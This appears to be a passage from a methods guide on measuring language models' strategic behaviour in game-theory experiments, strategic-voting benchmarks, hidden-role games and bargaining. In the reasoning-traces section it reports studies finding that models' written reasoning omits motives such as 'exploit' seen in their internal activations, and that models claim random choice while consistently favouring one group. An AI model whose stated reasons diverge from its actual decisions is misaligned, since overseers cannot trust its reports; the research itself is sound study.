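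Some replies will contain no usable choice, because the model refused, named both options or ran out of space. The program should log each of these cases separately and never substitute a default move. Suppose 10 per cent of replies are invalid and 60 per cent of the valid ones cooperate. If the model had always given a valid answer, its cooperation rate could have been anywhere from 54 to 64 per cent. Foster dropped any temperature setting (which controls how random the output is) at which fewer than 95 per cent of the replies in a first batch were valid, which is a sensible threshold to copy.

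### Actions, plans, probabilities and programs

In game theory, a strategy is a plan that covers every situation a player could face. A single action shows only what the player does in the situation that arose. If two agents cooperate for ten rounds, the data don't show how either would have responded to a defection.

Experimental economists use the strategy method to record choices for situations that play may not reach. They ask subjects before play what they would choose in each possible situation, then carry out the choice that applies. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second mover says what they would do if the first mover cooperates and what they would do if the first mover defects. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) found no significant difference in human cooperation between this method and ordinary play. But the form of the question can matter. *Strategy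 Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studied a game in which two players take turns either ending the game or passing on a growing pot. Asking people for a decision at every turn made no significant difference, but asking only where they would stop made games last significantly longer.

With a language model, the experimenter can ask each question in a fresh conversation so that no answer influences another, but the number of questions is an obstacle. A player in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma has 349,525 possible decision points, or 1,023 if the plan depends only on the opponent's moves. A written rule can cover them all, but a model may leave gaps in it. Sreedhar and Chilton had models write a strategy before five rounds of the ultimatum game, and one greedy proposer's plan covered how to raise the offer after a rejection but not what to do after an acceptance. When a single model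 wrote the plans and moves for both players, only 1 of 40 simulations went wrong because a player departed from its plan. But the plan was in view during play, so this shows that models follow a plan they have just written, not that the plan predicts how they would play without one.

Stated probabilities are the easiest data to collect. They show which mix of actions the model identifies as correct, but its actual choices may bear little relation to that mix. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model gave heads in 85 per cent of its "coin flips" and, when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, answered 42 in 78 per cent of 200 calls.

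A program specifies a move for every situation and can play thousands of games without another call to the model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) gave three models a general attitude, selfish or collective, and asked them to describe a strategy in words. The same model then turned each description into Python code that maps the history of the game to a move, which produced 9,216 strategies. An experimenter can read in the code that a strategy defects in the last round, which would take many games to establish from play. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the players submit programs that can read each other's code. A program can therefore make its cooperation depend on the other's code, which makes new equilibria possible. Those results don't carry over to agents that can't inspect each other.

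*PyGAAMAS* collected both single actions and programs from the same models, and the two often disagree.

| Task | Model | Single actions | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide $100 as dictator | GPT-4.5 | Keeps $50 (median) | Keeps about $70 |
| Respond to an offer of $40 out of $100 | Llama 3 | Usually accepts | Rejects anything below half |
| Follow an instruction to maximise total income | GPT-4.5 | 50% correct | 100% correct |
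| Follow an instruction to maximise the other player's income | Qwen3 | 80% correct | 0% correct |

Neither column should be treated as the model's real preference. Writing code may lead a model to consider cases that it skips when it makes a single move, and the model may also draw on published code for textbook games. The program scores are also probably less reliable than they look. Every accuracy score for programs is exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent, which suggests that each is based on very few programs, whereas each action score is an average of 30 answers. A study of deployed agents should use the same form as the agents themselves, with single actions for an agent that haggles message by message and programs for one that writes a bidding script.

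### Measuring a mixed strategy

In some games, any predictable choice loses, so a player needs a mixed strategy, which picks each action with a certain probability. Foster tested six models from 2026 on a version of matching pennies, in which one player (Row) wants their choices to match and the other (Column) wants them to differ. The table gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
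|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, each player's mix leaves the other indifferent between actions. If Row plays Top with probability p, Left pays Column 10p + 20(1 − p) and Right pays 20p + 10(1 − p). These are equal when p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Top pays Row 80q + 10(1 − q) and Bottom pays 10q + 20(1 − q). These are equal when q = 1/8. Row's $80 prize therefore affects Column's mix but not Row's. With reasoning on, each of the six models nonetheless chose Top in at least 95 per cent of replies at this ratio of prizes. In the original experiment, 96 per cent of the human subjects also chose Top.

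The experimenter estimates a mix by repeating the same prompt in fresh conversations and counting the answers. For n independent runs and a true rate p, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many runs. At a true rate of 50 per cent, the margin is about 18 percentage points either way with 30 runs and about 5 with 400.

Successive choices in one conversation aren't independent runs, because the model can see its earlier choices. Foster told models to pick between two letters with equal probability and showed them their earlier picks. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin flips would produce an even split in about 12 of 48.

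Pooling different versions of a prompt can also make a model look as if it mixes. When the top prize in Foster's game is $20 instead of $80, both players should choose each action half the time, and every reasoning model chose Top in about half of its replies as Row. But Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of those replies, and the other five models did so nearly as often. Their rates came out near 50 per cent because Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts. Affonso reports that models approximate the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, but that study randomised the order of options in every round, so a model that always took the first option would have seemed to mix perfectly. Experimenters should therefore calculate how often a model chooses each action within each version of the prompt before pooling the replies.

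Temperature causes a similar confusion. A model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If a model answers with a single letter and picks A 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, it will pick A 88 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. The experimenter chose the temperature, so none of these figures is the model's own mixed strategy. Raising the temperature moves the probability of each choice towards one half, which is Row's equilibrium probability in the $80 game but not Column's.

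Estimates of decision noise also depend on temperature. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted an extension of logit choice to the answers of 22 models, all at temperature 1. For single-letter answers, doubling the temperature would halve the estimated precision without any change in the model.

A model that fails to mix may have settled on the wrong probabilities, or it may be unable to act on the right ones. Foster tested the second possibility by stating the probabilities in the prompt and asking only for a choice. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 each picked the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal, so they never chose a letter they were told to choose one time in three. Training may be partly responsible, since *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness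 and Creativity* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 produced numbers that looked far more random than those from versions trained further as assistants.

Giving models a tool that returns a random number largely solved the problem of following a given mix of probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points. In the game, where models had to choose their own probabilities, Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium. When the top prize was large, Gemma 4 used the tool in only 7 per cent of decisions and kept choosing Top.

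### Asking what the model expects

An odd choice may be a sensible response to an unusual expectation about the opponent, so experimenters often ask for the expectation as well. They should ask for the probability of the opponent's move and score the answer with the Brier rule. If the model gives probability p to action A, and x is 1 when the opponent plays A and 0 otherwise, the score is (p − x)², and lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. An agent that believes the probability is 70 per cent has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 70 per cent, 0.25 if it reports 50 and 0.30 if it reports 100, so reporting its true belief gives the best expected score. Economists can pay human subjects according to this score to encourage honesty, but with a model the rule only measures accuracy.

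Scoring is most reliable when the experimenter knows the truth at every step. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) used a variant of chess in which a player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. The models named the squares where they thought the royal piece was, and the experiment scored these guesses on every turn with a well-formed answer. Scoring only when a capture revealed the truth would have given far fewer scored guesses, and a biased sample.

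Asking a model to predict its opponent's move may change the model's own choice, because the answer stays in the prompt. A model that has just written that its opponent will probably defect may become more likely to defect itself. A study therefore needs a comparison group that makes the same choice without being asked for a prediction. Evidence on the size of this effect in language models is hard to find, so it isn't safe to assume the effect is small.

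Experimenters can also copy a conversation with a language model just before the choice, which is impossible with people. They can then ask for the belief in one copy and the move in the other, so that asking about the belief can't affect the move. But a reasoning model will think separately in each copy, so the belief it reports may not be the one behind the move. The comparison therefore has to rest on averages over many copies.

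### Choosing the opponent

| Opponent | What the results identify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted player | The agent's response to a known pattern of play | Its response to less regular partners |
| Copy of the same model | The outcome when one model fills every role | Whether it cooperates unconditionally or only in return |
| Different model | The outcome for that pair | How far each model is responsible |
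| Human | The outcome with people | How much depends on people's ideas about machines |

Scripted opponents work well for testing capability because the experimenter can calculate the best reply. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the standard payoffs and told their model that the game had a 70 per cent chance of continuing after each round. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation then earns 10 points on average (3 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7² × 3 + …), while steady defection earns about 7.3. Against a player who always cooperates, steady defection earns about 16.7. Whether a given cooperation rate is good play therefore depends on the opponent.

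The model usually recognised the unconditional cooperator and exploited it. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning lowered its probability of choosing the best action from 71 to 35 per cent. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects. The ten-round history may have contributed to this mistake.

Self-play can't reveal this kind of response. Two agents that always cooperate produce the same record as two that play tit-for-tat, although only the agents that always cooperate are easy to exploit. Cross-play pairs different models, so each model meets more varied behavior. Affonso ran 16 models in all 120 pairings, and cooperative models cooperated less when their partners defected. A model's average over such pairings depends on which other models are in the pool.

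Using an opponent that plays the exact equilibrium avoids dependence on a pool of opponents. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten models against such an opponent in 27 solved games and had each model play both seats of the same deals, which reduces the effect of luck. This method is good for detecting losing moves but poor for testing mixing. Against an equilibrium opponent, every action in a player's own equilibrium mix has the same expected payoff, so a player who always picks the same one does no worse than a player who mixes. This explains how one model in *GENSTRAT* could match the equilibrium's results without randomising as the equilibrium does.

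Testing whether predictability hurts a model requires an opponent that tries to exploit it. Foster used half of each model's replies to find the best counter-move and tested that move on the other half. Even when the models had the random-number tool, the opponent earned roughly 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six.

Human opponents bring expectations to the game. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) compared people's choices and beliefs when they played a number-guessing game against other people or against language models. A study should therefore report whether participants know they face a model, because that knowledge is a condition of the experiment.

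### What reasoning traces can support

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this trace often seems to explain the choice. It is most useful for finding mistakes. If a trace adds up the payoffs wrongly, the experimenter can confirm the problem with a comprehension question. A trace can also show that a model worked something out but didn't act on it. Foster read 68 replies from the matching pennies game, including 16 from Gemma 4. In all 16, the model calculated the correct equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action, in one case "since I have to pick one", so its failure to mix was not due to miscalculating the equilibrium.

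The reasons a model gives for its choice are weaker evidence. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, found that models often claimed to choose at random between two groups of people while consistently favouring the same one. Tirapongprasert's team also raises the concern that a reasoning trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer, citing 2025 papers by Chen and colleagues and by Arcuschin and colleagues.

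Tirapongprasert and colleagues' own results are more favourable to reasoning traces. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model what type of opponent it faced and what it would do. The model's belief about its opponent typically settled 29 per cent of the way through the trace against a player who always defects, and 88 per cent through against tit-for-tat. Its decision settled only at about 98 per cent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse, so the written reasoning probably influenced this model's choices. They also deleted individual sentences and measured how the model's predictions for the later text changed. This test shows that later reasoning depends on earlier reasoning, but not which sentence decided the move.

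The traces also left things out. In 74 per cent of rounds, "exploit" or a related word was among the top candidates that Tirapongprasert and colleagues decoded from the model's internal activations but appeared nowhere in its written reasoning. That figure needs some caution because the method lists 20 candidate words at every position in a long text, so any word has many chances to appear. All of these results come from one fairly small model playing one game.

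Comparing models by their vocabulary is riskier still. Foster's keyword search found "Nash" in 99 per cent of Gemma 4's replies and 6 per cent of GPT-6 Luna's, but Foster had Gemma 4's full reasoning and only a summary of GPT-6 Luna's. Affonso found that Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round nine and about defecting in round ten, just as their play changed. This fits a deliberate plan to defect at the end, but a model that is about to defect will tend to write about defecting whatever its reason, so the text adds little evidence beyond the choices themselves. The text is more useful for generating predictions. If these models cooperate only to protect their reputation, they should keep cooperating in round ten when the rules say that the game may continue, which an experimenter can test.

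## Measuring strategic voting

An election is a game in which each player's action is a ballot and the payoff depends only on who wins. Strategic behavior is unusually easy to measure in a small election because an experimenter can give the agent a ranking of the candidates, try every ballot it could cast, and determine exactly which ones would have given it the best result.

### Sincere ballots and profitable misreports

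A sincere ballot reports the voter's true preferences in the form the voting rule requires. A misreport is any other valid ballot. A misreport is profitable if it elects a candidate whom the voter prefers to the one who would have won with the sincere ballot. An election is manipulable for a voter who has a profitable misreport.

Suppose five voters, including the agent, choose between A, B and C under plurality. The candidate with the most votes wins, and ties go to C. The agent ranks A over B over C. Of the other four voters, two vote for B and two for C. If the agent votes for A, B and C tie with two votes each and C wins, which is the agent's worst outcome. If the agent votes for B, B wins with three votes. The agent cannot make A win, so voting for B is its best reply.

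Opportunities like this exist under almost any voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, published in 1973 and 1975, applies to elections with at least three candidates. It covers every rule that always picks the same winner from the same ballots, lets each candidate win under some set of ballots, and has no dictator whose favourite always wins. Under any such rule, some voter can gain by misreporting their preferences in at least one possible election. With two candidates, majority voting creates no such opportunity, because a vote for the candidate you like less can only help that candidate. Rules differ in how common manipulable elections are and how hard the profitable ballot is to find.

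Most recent models know when the theorem applies. Peters (2026), in *Social Choice Quiz Results*, gave ten models a quiz on voting theory, one of them twice. In nine of the eleven runs, the model correctly answered that the theorem covers elections with three candidates but not elections with two. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 20 of the 25 questions right. But a model that knows the theory may still fail to find the ballot that would get it a better outcome in a particular election, just as GPT-4 could recommend taking turns in the concert game but didn't take turns when it played.

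A program can find that ballot by counting the votes once for each ballot the agent could cast. This takes almost no time, since there are only 6 possible rankings of three candidates and 120 of five. Voting also requires less information about payoffs than most games do. If the agent can see the other ballots, it can know who would win under each ballot it might cast, so a ranking of the candidates is enough to identify its best ballot. The agent has no numerical payoffs to multiply or misread, although it may still not vote according to the ranking in its prompt.

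How strongly the agent prefers one option to another matters when it doesn't know how the others will vote. Suppose it values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and thinks the other four will vote either B, B, C, C or A, A, C, C. Against B, B, C, C, voting for B instead of A gains 1. Against A, A, C, C, it loses 2, because A would have won and C wins the tie instead. Voting for B is therefore worthwhile only if the agent gives B, B, C, C a probability above 2/3. If it valued B at 1.8, the threshold would fall to about 53 per cent. An experimenter who saw a sincere vote here couldn't tell whether the agent had missed the opportunity, thought it unlikely or cared a great deal about A. A test of capability should therefore show the agent the other ballots.

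### The oracle benchmark

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle. A program called an oracle tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones are profitable and which are best. The model is one of five voters in each election. Its prompt contains its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order.

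The benchmark covers five voting rules. If we extend the example so that the two B voters and the two C voters all rank A second, the five rules produce three different winners from sincere ballots.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Sincere winner in the example | Random discovery rate in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | C | 27% |
| Instant runoff | Drop the candidate with the fewest first places, pass those ballots to their next choice, repeat | B | 30% |
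| Approval | Voters approve sets of candidates; most approvals wins | A (if all approve their top two) | 19% |
| Borda | More points for higher places; most points wins | A | 13% |
| Copeland | Majority vote between each pair; best record wins | A | 22% |

The agent can gain by misreporting its preferences only under plurality here. Under instant runoff, its ballot transfers to B once A is eliminated, so a sincere ballot already elects the best candidate the agent can get.

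The last column of the table gives the share of the benchmark's manipulable elections in which a randomly chosen ballot would be profitable. A model's score needs comparing with this random rate for the same rule, because a model that found a profitable ballot 30 per cent of the time would be at chance under instant runoff and well above it under Borda. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for those networks to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively difficult, even though a random ballot is more often profitable under instant runoff.

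The benchmark has 600 elections, each with three, four or five candidates. For each combination of voting rule and number of candidates, a generator draws every voter's ranking at random until it has 20 manipulable elections and 20 that are not manipulable. This even split tests whether a model takes opportunities to vote strategically and whether it refrains when there are none. But the resulting rates don't measure how often a model would vote strategically in ordinary elections, where opportunities may be much rarer and voters' preferences are not random.

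Each election comes with four prompts, which differ in how they frame the task.

- The sincere prompt tells the model to vote according to its true preferences.
- The strategic prompt allows any valid ballot and sets the goal of electing the most preferred possible winner.
- The civic prompt adds that honest voting is important for collective decisions.
- The expert prompt casts the model as a specialist in voting theory who must find the ballot with the best achievable winner.

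The strategic and expert prompts measure capability. The sincere prompt measures fidelity, since a model that misreports its preferences under that prompt disobeys the instruction, even if misreporting helps it get a better outcome. The civic prompt comes closest to measuring disposition, but it pushes the model towards honesty. A prompt that only asked for a ballot would test disposition better, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

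Differences between the prompts may also be hard to interpret, because the expert prompt changes both the model's role and the wording of its goal. A better score wouldn't show which change helped. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that two logically equivalent prompts led to significantly different choices when models from several families voted on a question where individual and group interests conflicted. Each of the benchmark's framings therefore needs at least two paraphrases, to show how much of a difference comes from wording alone.

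A more practical problem is that every prompt tells the model to output only a ballot, and the design caps replies at 256 tokens. A model without hidden reasoning would have to choose its ballot before working through the count. A reasoning model might reach the cap before it answered, if its provider counts hidden reasoning towards it.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues planned to collect 9,600 replies from four models, but their paper reports no results from any language model, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere as of October 2026. The paper reports scores for three simple policies: always voting sincerely, picking a ballot at random, and following the oracle.

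### What the rates count

The benchmark scores ballots with five rates. A voter who is always sincere scores zero on all of them. The oracle scores 100 per cent on discovery and optimality and zero on the other three.

| Rate | Elections it covers | What it counts | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Manipulable | Ballots that elect someone better than the sincere winner | 22% |
| Optimality | Manipulable | Ballots that elect the best candidate the voter can get | 21% |
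| Near miss | Manipulable | Valid ballots that differ from the sincere one but gain nothing | 71% |
| False manipulation | Not manipulable | Valid ballots that differ from the sincere one | 93% |
| Invalid ballot | All | Replies without a valid ballot | 0% |

The names of the discovery and optimality rates describe what they measure. In the plurality example, two of the six rankings put B first, so a random ballot succeeds one time in three. With four candidates, one ranking in four elects the best achievable winner, and with five, one in five does. The average of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 is 26.1 per cent, which matches the benchmark's random optimality rate for plurality.

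The other names are less accurate. The benchmark requires a complete ranking even under plurality, where only first place counts. It would label the six possible ballots in the example as follows.

| Ballot | Winner | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C | Sincere |
| A, C, B | C | Near miss |
| B, A, C | B | Discovery and optimal |
| B, C, A | B | Discovery and optimal |
| C, A, B | C | Near miss |
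| C, B, A | C | Near miss |

The ballot A, C, B is a vote for A, just like the sincere ballot, and the two ballots that start with C are votes for the agent's last choice. None of the three comes close to succeeding. In an election that can't be manipulated, the same harmless swap of B and C would count as a false manipulation. With five candidates, the 24 rankings that put the agent's favourite first are all the same vote, but 23 of them would count as false manipulations.

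This also explains why the random rate is as high as 93 per cent. The rate is the chance that a random ballot differs from the sincere one, averaged over the five rules and three numbers of candidates, and it would be the same for any elections with those ballots. The easiest fix would be to have plurality ballots name a single candidate, which would lower the random rate for plurality to 74 per cent.

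Approval voting has a related problem, because a ranking doesn't determine how many candidates a voter should approve. The benchmark defines the sincere ballot as the top half of the ranking, rounded up, which is A and B in the example. A voter who approves only A has not misstated any preference, but the benchmark counts that ballot as insincere. A fairer definition would count a ballot as sincere if the voter prefers every approved candidate to every unapproved one. Discovery would then need a new baseline, because a voter would have several sincere ballots, which could elect different winners.

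Invalid ballots count as neither discoveries nor false manipulations. A model therefore gets no credit for a broken reply, but invalid ballots also lower its false-manipulation rate, which can make it look restrained. A model that gave invalid replies half the time and random ballots otherwise would have a false-manipulation rate of about 46 per cent, half that of a model that always voted randomly. Authors should therefore also report the false-manipulation rate among valid ballots.

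A high discovery rate does not by itself show that an agent considered the other ballots. In a three-candidate plurality election, an agent could find every profitable misreport by always voting for its second choice. If a sincere vote would elect the agent's first choice, it has nothing to gain by misreporting, and if a sincere vote would elect its second choice, no other vote could elect the first. A misreport is therefore profitable only when a sincere vote would elect the agent's last choice and a vote for its second choice would prevent that.

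A useful summary score is the discovery rate plus the near-miss rate, minus the false-manipulation rate. The first two rates add up to the share of manipulable elections in which the agent departs from its sincere ballot. The score is zero for an agent that always votes sincerely, always backs its second choice or votes at random, and 100 for the oracle. It tests whether an agent misreports at the right times, just as the incentive check compares choices when different actions are best. The discovery rate tests whether the agent also picks the right ballot. An agent that shuffles the lower places on its ballot equally often whether or not the election is manipulable loses little on the summary score, because most of the effect cancels out.

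Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also measure how many places a ballot moves the winner up or down the agent's ranking. This shows when a ballot harms the agent, whereas the near-miss rate does not separate harmful ballots from those that have no effect. In manipulable elections, the oracle improves the winner by 1.26 places on average. Random ballots improve it by only 0.05 places because, although 22 per cent of them are profitable, many others elect someone worse than the sincere winner.

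The sample is large enough for an overall score but small for comparing rules. Each rule has 60 manipulable elections, so a discovery rate near one half for one model and one prompt has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Combining prompts adds replies but no new elections, so the planned analysis correctly calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole elections, together with every reply to them.

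### Assigned rankings and the model's own views

All these scores depend on a ranking that the experimenter supplies. As with any assigned goal, they partly measure whether the model obeys, but the experimenter knows which ballot is sincere. If the experimenter instead asks the model to vote on its own views, there is no known ranking against which to score its votes for sincerity. A vote for B could come from an agent that prefers B, from one that prefers A and is voting strategically, or from a habit of picking the second item on a list.

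An experimenter can ask the model to rank the candidates in a separate conversation and compare its vote with that ranking, but the stated ranking may not be the one that guides the vote. The experimenter can also keep the candidates fixed and change what the model is told about how others voted. A strategic voter abandons a favourite who can't win and returns when its vote could elect that favourite, while an agent that follows the crowd backs the leader in both cases. Even a clear strategic pattern would show only that the votes are consistent with some ranking.

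*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024), an early study of GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B, recorded votes of this kind. It repeated an experiment in which 180 students voted on 24 urban projects in Zurich, using 180 simulated voters from each model. The basic prompt described the voter only as a university student in Zurich and asked for projects it would personally like. GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, while LLaMA-2 leaned towards cheaper projects and ones for children. These are dispositions, and the prompt gives no basis for judging them right or wrong.

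Yang and colleagues also compared four ballot formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, ranking five, and dividing ten points. They measured agreement between the project rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. Average agreement between formats was 0.81 for the human voters, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Strategic voters may have reason to vote differently when the format changes, but strategy is unlikely to explain these results because the prompts contained nothing about how others would vote. Reversing the project list changed LLaMA-2's results even more, with a τ of −0.2 between the rankings from the original and reversed lists. LLaMA-2 also often allocated more than ten points. Both models are several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

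In another version, the prompt described each student's favourite type of project, home district and priorities, as reported in a survey. The average overlap between GPT-4's ballot and the matching student's rose from 0.18 to 0.30, where 1 would mean identical ballots. But GPT-4 followed the descriptions too closely and gave more votes to the stated district and type of project than the students did. The descriptions also don't give a full ranking of the 24 projects, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular ballot was sincere.

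### Models as stand-ins for human voters

Other researchers want to know whether a model could vote on a person's behalf. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; revised journal version 2026) simulates more than 50,000 voters from survey descriptions of real people and compares the simulated ballots with those people's own choices.

The 363 elections that the paper calls real-world are simulations. Their data come from US election surveys in 2012, 2016 and 2020, and from one 2023 campaign in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend part of the city's budget. Combining these data with different models, voter descriptions, ballot formats and counting rules produced 21 simulated US elections, 207 based on a survey before the Aarau vote and 135 based on the vote itself. Because the simulations are variations on a few real decisions, they are a weaker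 basis for generalising than 363 independent elections would be.

| Data | Options | Average match with human ballots |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28% |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 5.7% |

Random guesses would also match less often as the number of options grew, so the fall in the match rate overstates how much worse the models became. The US prompts could include a voter's party and ideology, which make the vote fairly easy to predict. Across the study, an ordinary neural network trained on the same kinds of traits matched individual ballots slightly better than the language models.

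None of this measures strategic voting. The models' best results come from elections with two options, where a voter can't gain by misreporting their preference under majority rule. With more options, the human ballots may themselves be strategic. If a resident of Aarau dropped a hopeless favourite and backed a project with a better chance, a model that copied the ballot would miss the resident's real preference. A model acting for that person could aim to reproduce the ballot they would likely cast or to get them the best result. Comparison with human ballots suits the first goal, while the second needs the person's ranking and something like the oracle.

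Majumdar and colleagues also report that human choices agreed across ballot formats 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Part of that gap arises because people in the Aarau vote filled in only a points ballot, and the researchers derived the other two formats from it, so the human versions were bound to agree. The five-option survey is the fairer comparison because it asked people to vote in each format.

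Errors in individual ballots partly cancelled out in the count. Under two proportional rules, which spread the budget across groups of voters, the simulated electorate's winning projects matched the real ones 69.9 per cent of the time on average. These rules tend to fund many cheap projects, which makes a match easier, but they still did better than funding the most popular projects when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners. Reporting only the winners would hide most of the mistakes in the ballots.

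### Votes in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games, players vote on which player has a particular role, rather than on whom they want to win. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) uses a board game called The Chameleon. In its version, four players see the same list of 16 words. Three know which one is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player says one word as a clue, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick someone else, but even if they pick correctly, it can still win by guessing the secret word.

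Karabag and colleagues ran 100 games with each of six models in the three informed roles, always with GPT-5 as the chameleon. The vote identified the chameleon in 23 to 64 per cent of games, compared with 25 per cent by chance. With 100 games each, the rates for Qwen3 32B (23 per cent) and Llama 3.1 70B (29 per cent) can't be distinguished from chance. Once identified, the chameleon guessed the word at least 82 per cent of the time, so the informed players won only 0 to 6 per cent of games. GPT-5 in the informed roles had the highest identification rate, 64 per cent, but won no games because the chameleon guessed the word every time it was identified.

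The informed players could do much better by giving the same clue whatever the secret word was. The vote would then identify the chameleon one time in four, and the chameleon would guess the word wrong 15 times in 16, for a win rate of 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23 per cent. Clues that point clearly to the word help the informed players recognise one another but also reveal it to the chameleon. Karabag and colleagues conclude that the models revealed too much, a failure that the win rate alone wouldn't distinguish from poor voting.

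The identification rate doesn't measure voting skill alone either. Obvious clues make the chameleon easier to spot, so GPT-5's 64 per cent may be due as much to the clues its copies gave as to how well they judged them. An experimenter could separate the two effects by recording games up to the vote and asking every model to vote on the same clues.

Even then, a correct vote may not be sincere. The experimenter knows who the chameleon is, but not whom the voter suspects. The informed players want to identify the chameleon and normally have little reason to hide their suspicions, whereas the chameleon gains by directing votes at someone else. To test for sincerity, the experimenter would have to ask the player whom it suspects in a copy of the conversation, then compare its answers with its votes over many games.

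## Measuring bargaining

Unlike voters, who choose among fixed outcomes, bargainers create the outcome themselves and may end up with nothing to divide. A bargaining study therefore has to measure both how much value the players secure and who gets it. Most studies use one of three designs: a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, alternating offers with a penalty for delay, or free-text negotiation in which neither side knows what the other would accept.

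### The ultimatum game

Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game has $100 to divide and makes an offer in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, because refusing leaves both players with nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this offers $1 and keeps $99, and this split is the selfish benchmark.

The game has other Nash equilibria. If the responder would reject anything under $50, the proposer's best reply is to offer $50, and the responder never has to carry out the threat. Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means a best reply at every decision point, including those that play doesn't reach.

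In the ultimatum game, people play far from the benchmark. According to the studies that Sreedhar and Chilton cite, proposers most often offer 40 to 50 per cent, and responders reject offers of 10 per cent about nine times in ten. Against such responders, a proposer splitting $100 earns only $9 on average by offering $10, while an accepted offer of $50 earns $50. A generous offer is therefore weak evidence of fairness. In the dictator game the responder cannot reject the offer, so comparing an agent's offers in the two games gives an estimate of how much of its generosity is strategic.

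Responses are easier to interpret, because in a single round accepting any positive offer pays more than refusing it. The most informative measure is the lowest offer an agent accepts, which an experimenter can find with the strategy method. In the game used by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, proposers chose between an equal split and one unequal split, and each strategy consisted of only two probabilities, one of proposing the equal split and one of accepting the unequal one. With this format, an experimenter can estimate an agent's threshold only roughly, by comparing its answers under different payoffs.

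### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, a responder who refuses an offer makes the next one, and play can continue indefinitely. With a discount factor d of 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and keeps x one round later, which is worth dx now. The proposer has to offer exactly that much, so x = 1 − dx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + d). At d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 per cent and the responder gets 47. Both can work this out in advance, so they agree in the first round.

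*Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the proposer's share when the players differ in patience. If the proposer's discount factor is p and the responder's is r, the proposer gets (1 − r)/(1 − pr). A proposer with a discount factor of 0.95 gets 83 per cent against a responder with a factor of 0.8. If the factors are swapped, the proposer gets 21 per cent, so patience can matter far more than moving first.

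A known deadline also changes the benchmark. Whoever proposes in the last round can demand everything, and backward induction then gives the first proposer a share of (1 − (−d)ⁿ)/(1 + d) in a game of n rounds, where d is the discount factor. If d = 0.9 for both players, the first proposer gets 69 per cent in an 11-round game but only 38 per cent in a 12-round game, because the other player makes the twelfth proposal. An experimenter who compared 12-round games with the open-ended benchmark of 53 per cent would wrongly conclude that a first proposer who correctly settled for 38 per cent had bargained weakly.

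### Private values

In the third design, a seller has a cost, a buyer has a value, and neither knows the other's figure. The natural benchmark is the Pareto bound, the largest total gain the players could reach without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. For a seller with a cost of 40 and a buyer with a value of 100, the bound is 60. Even perfect bargainers can't always reach it, because each has a reason to lie about their own figure.

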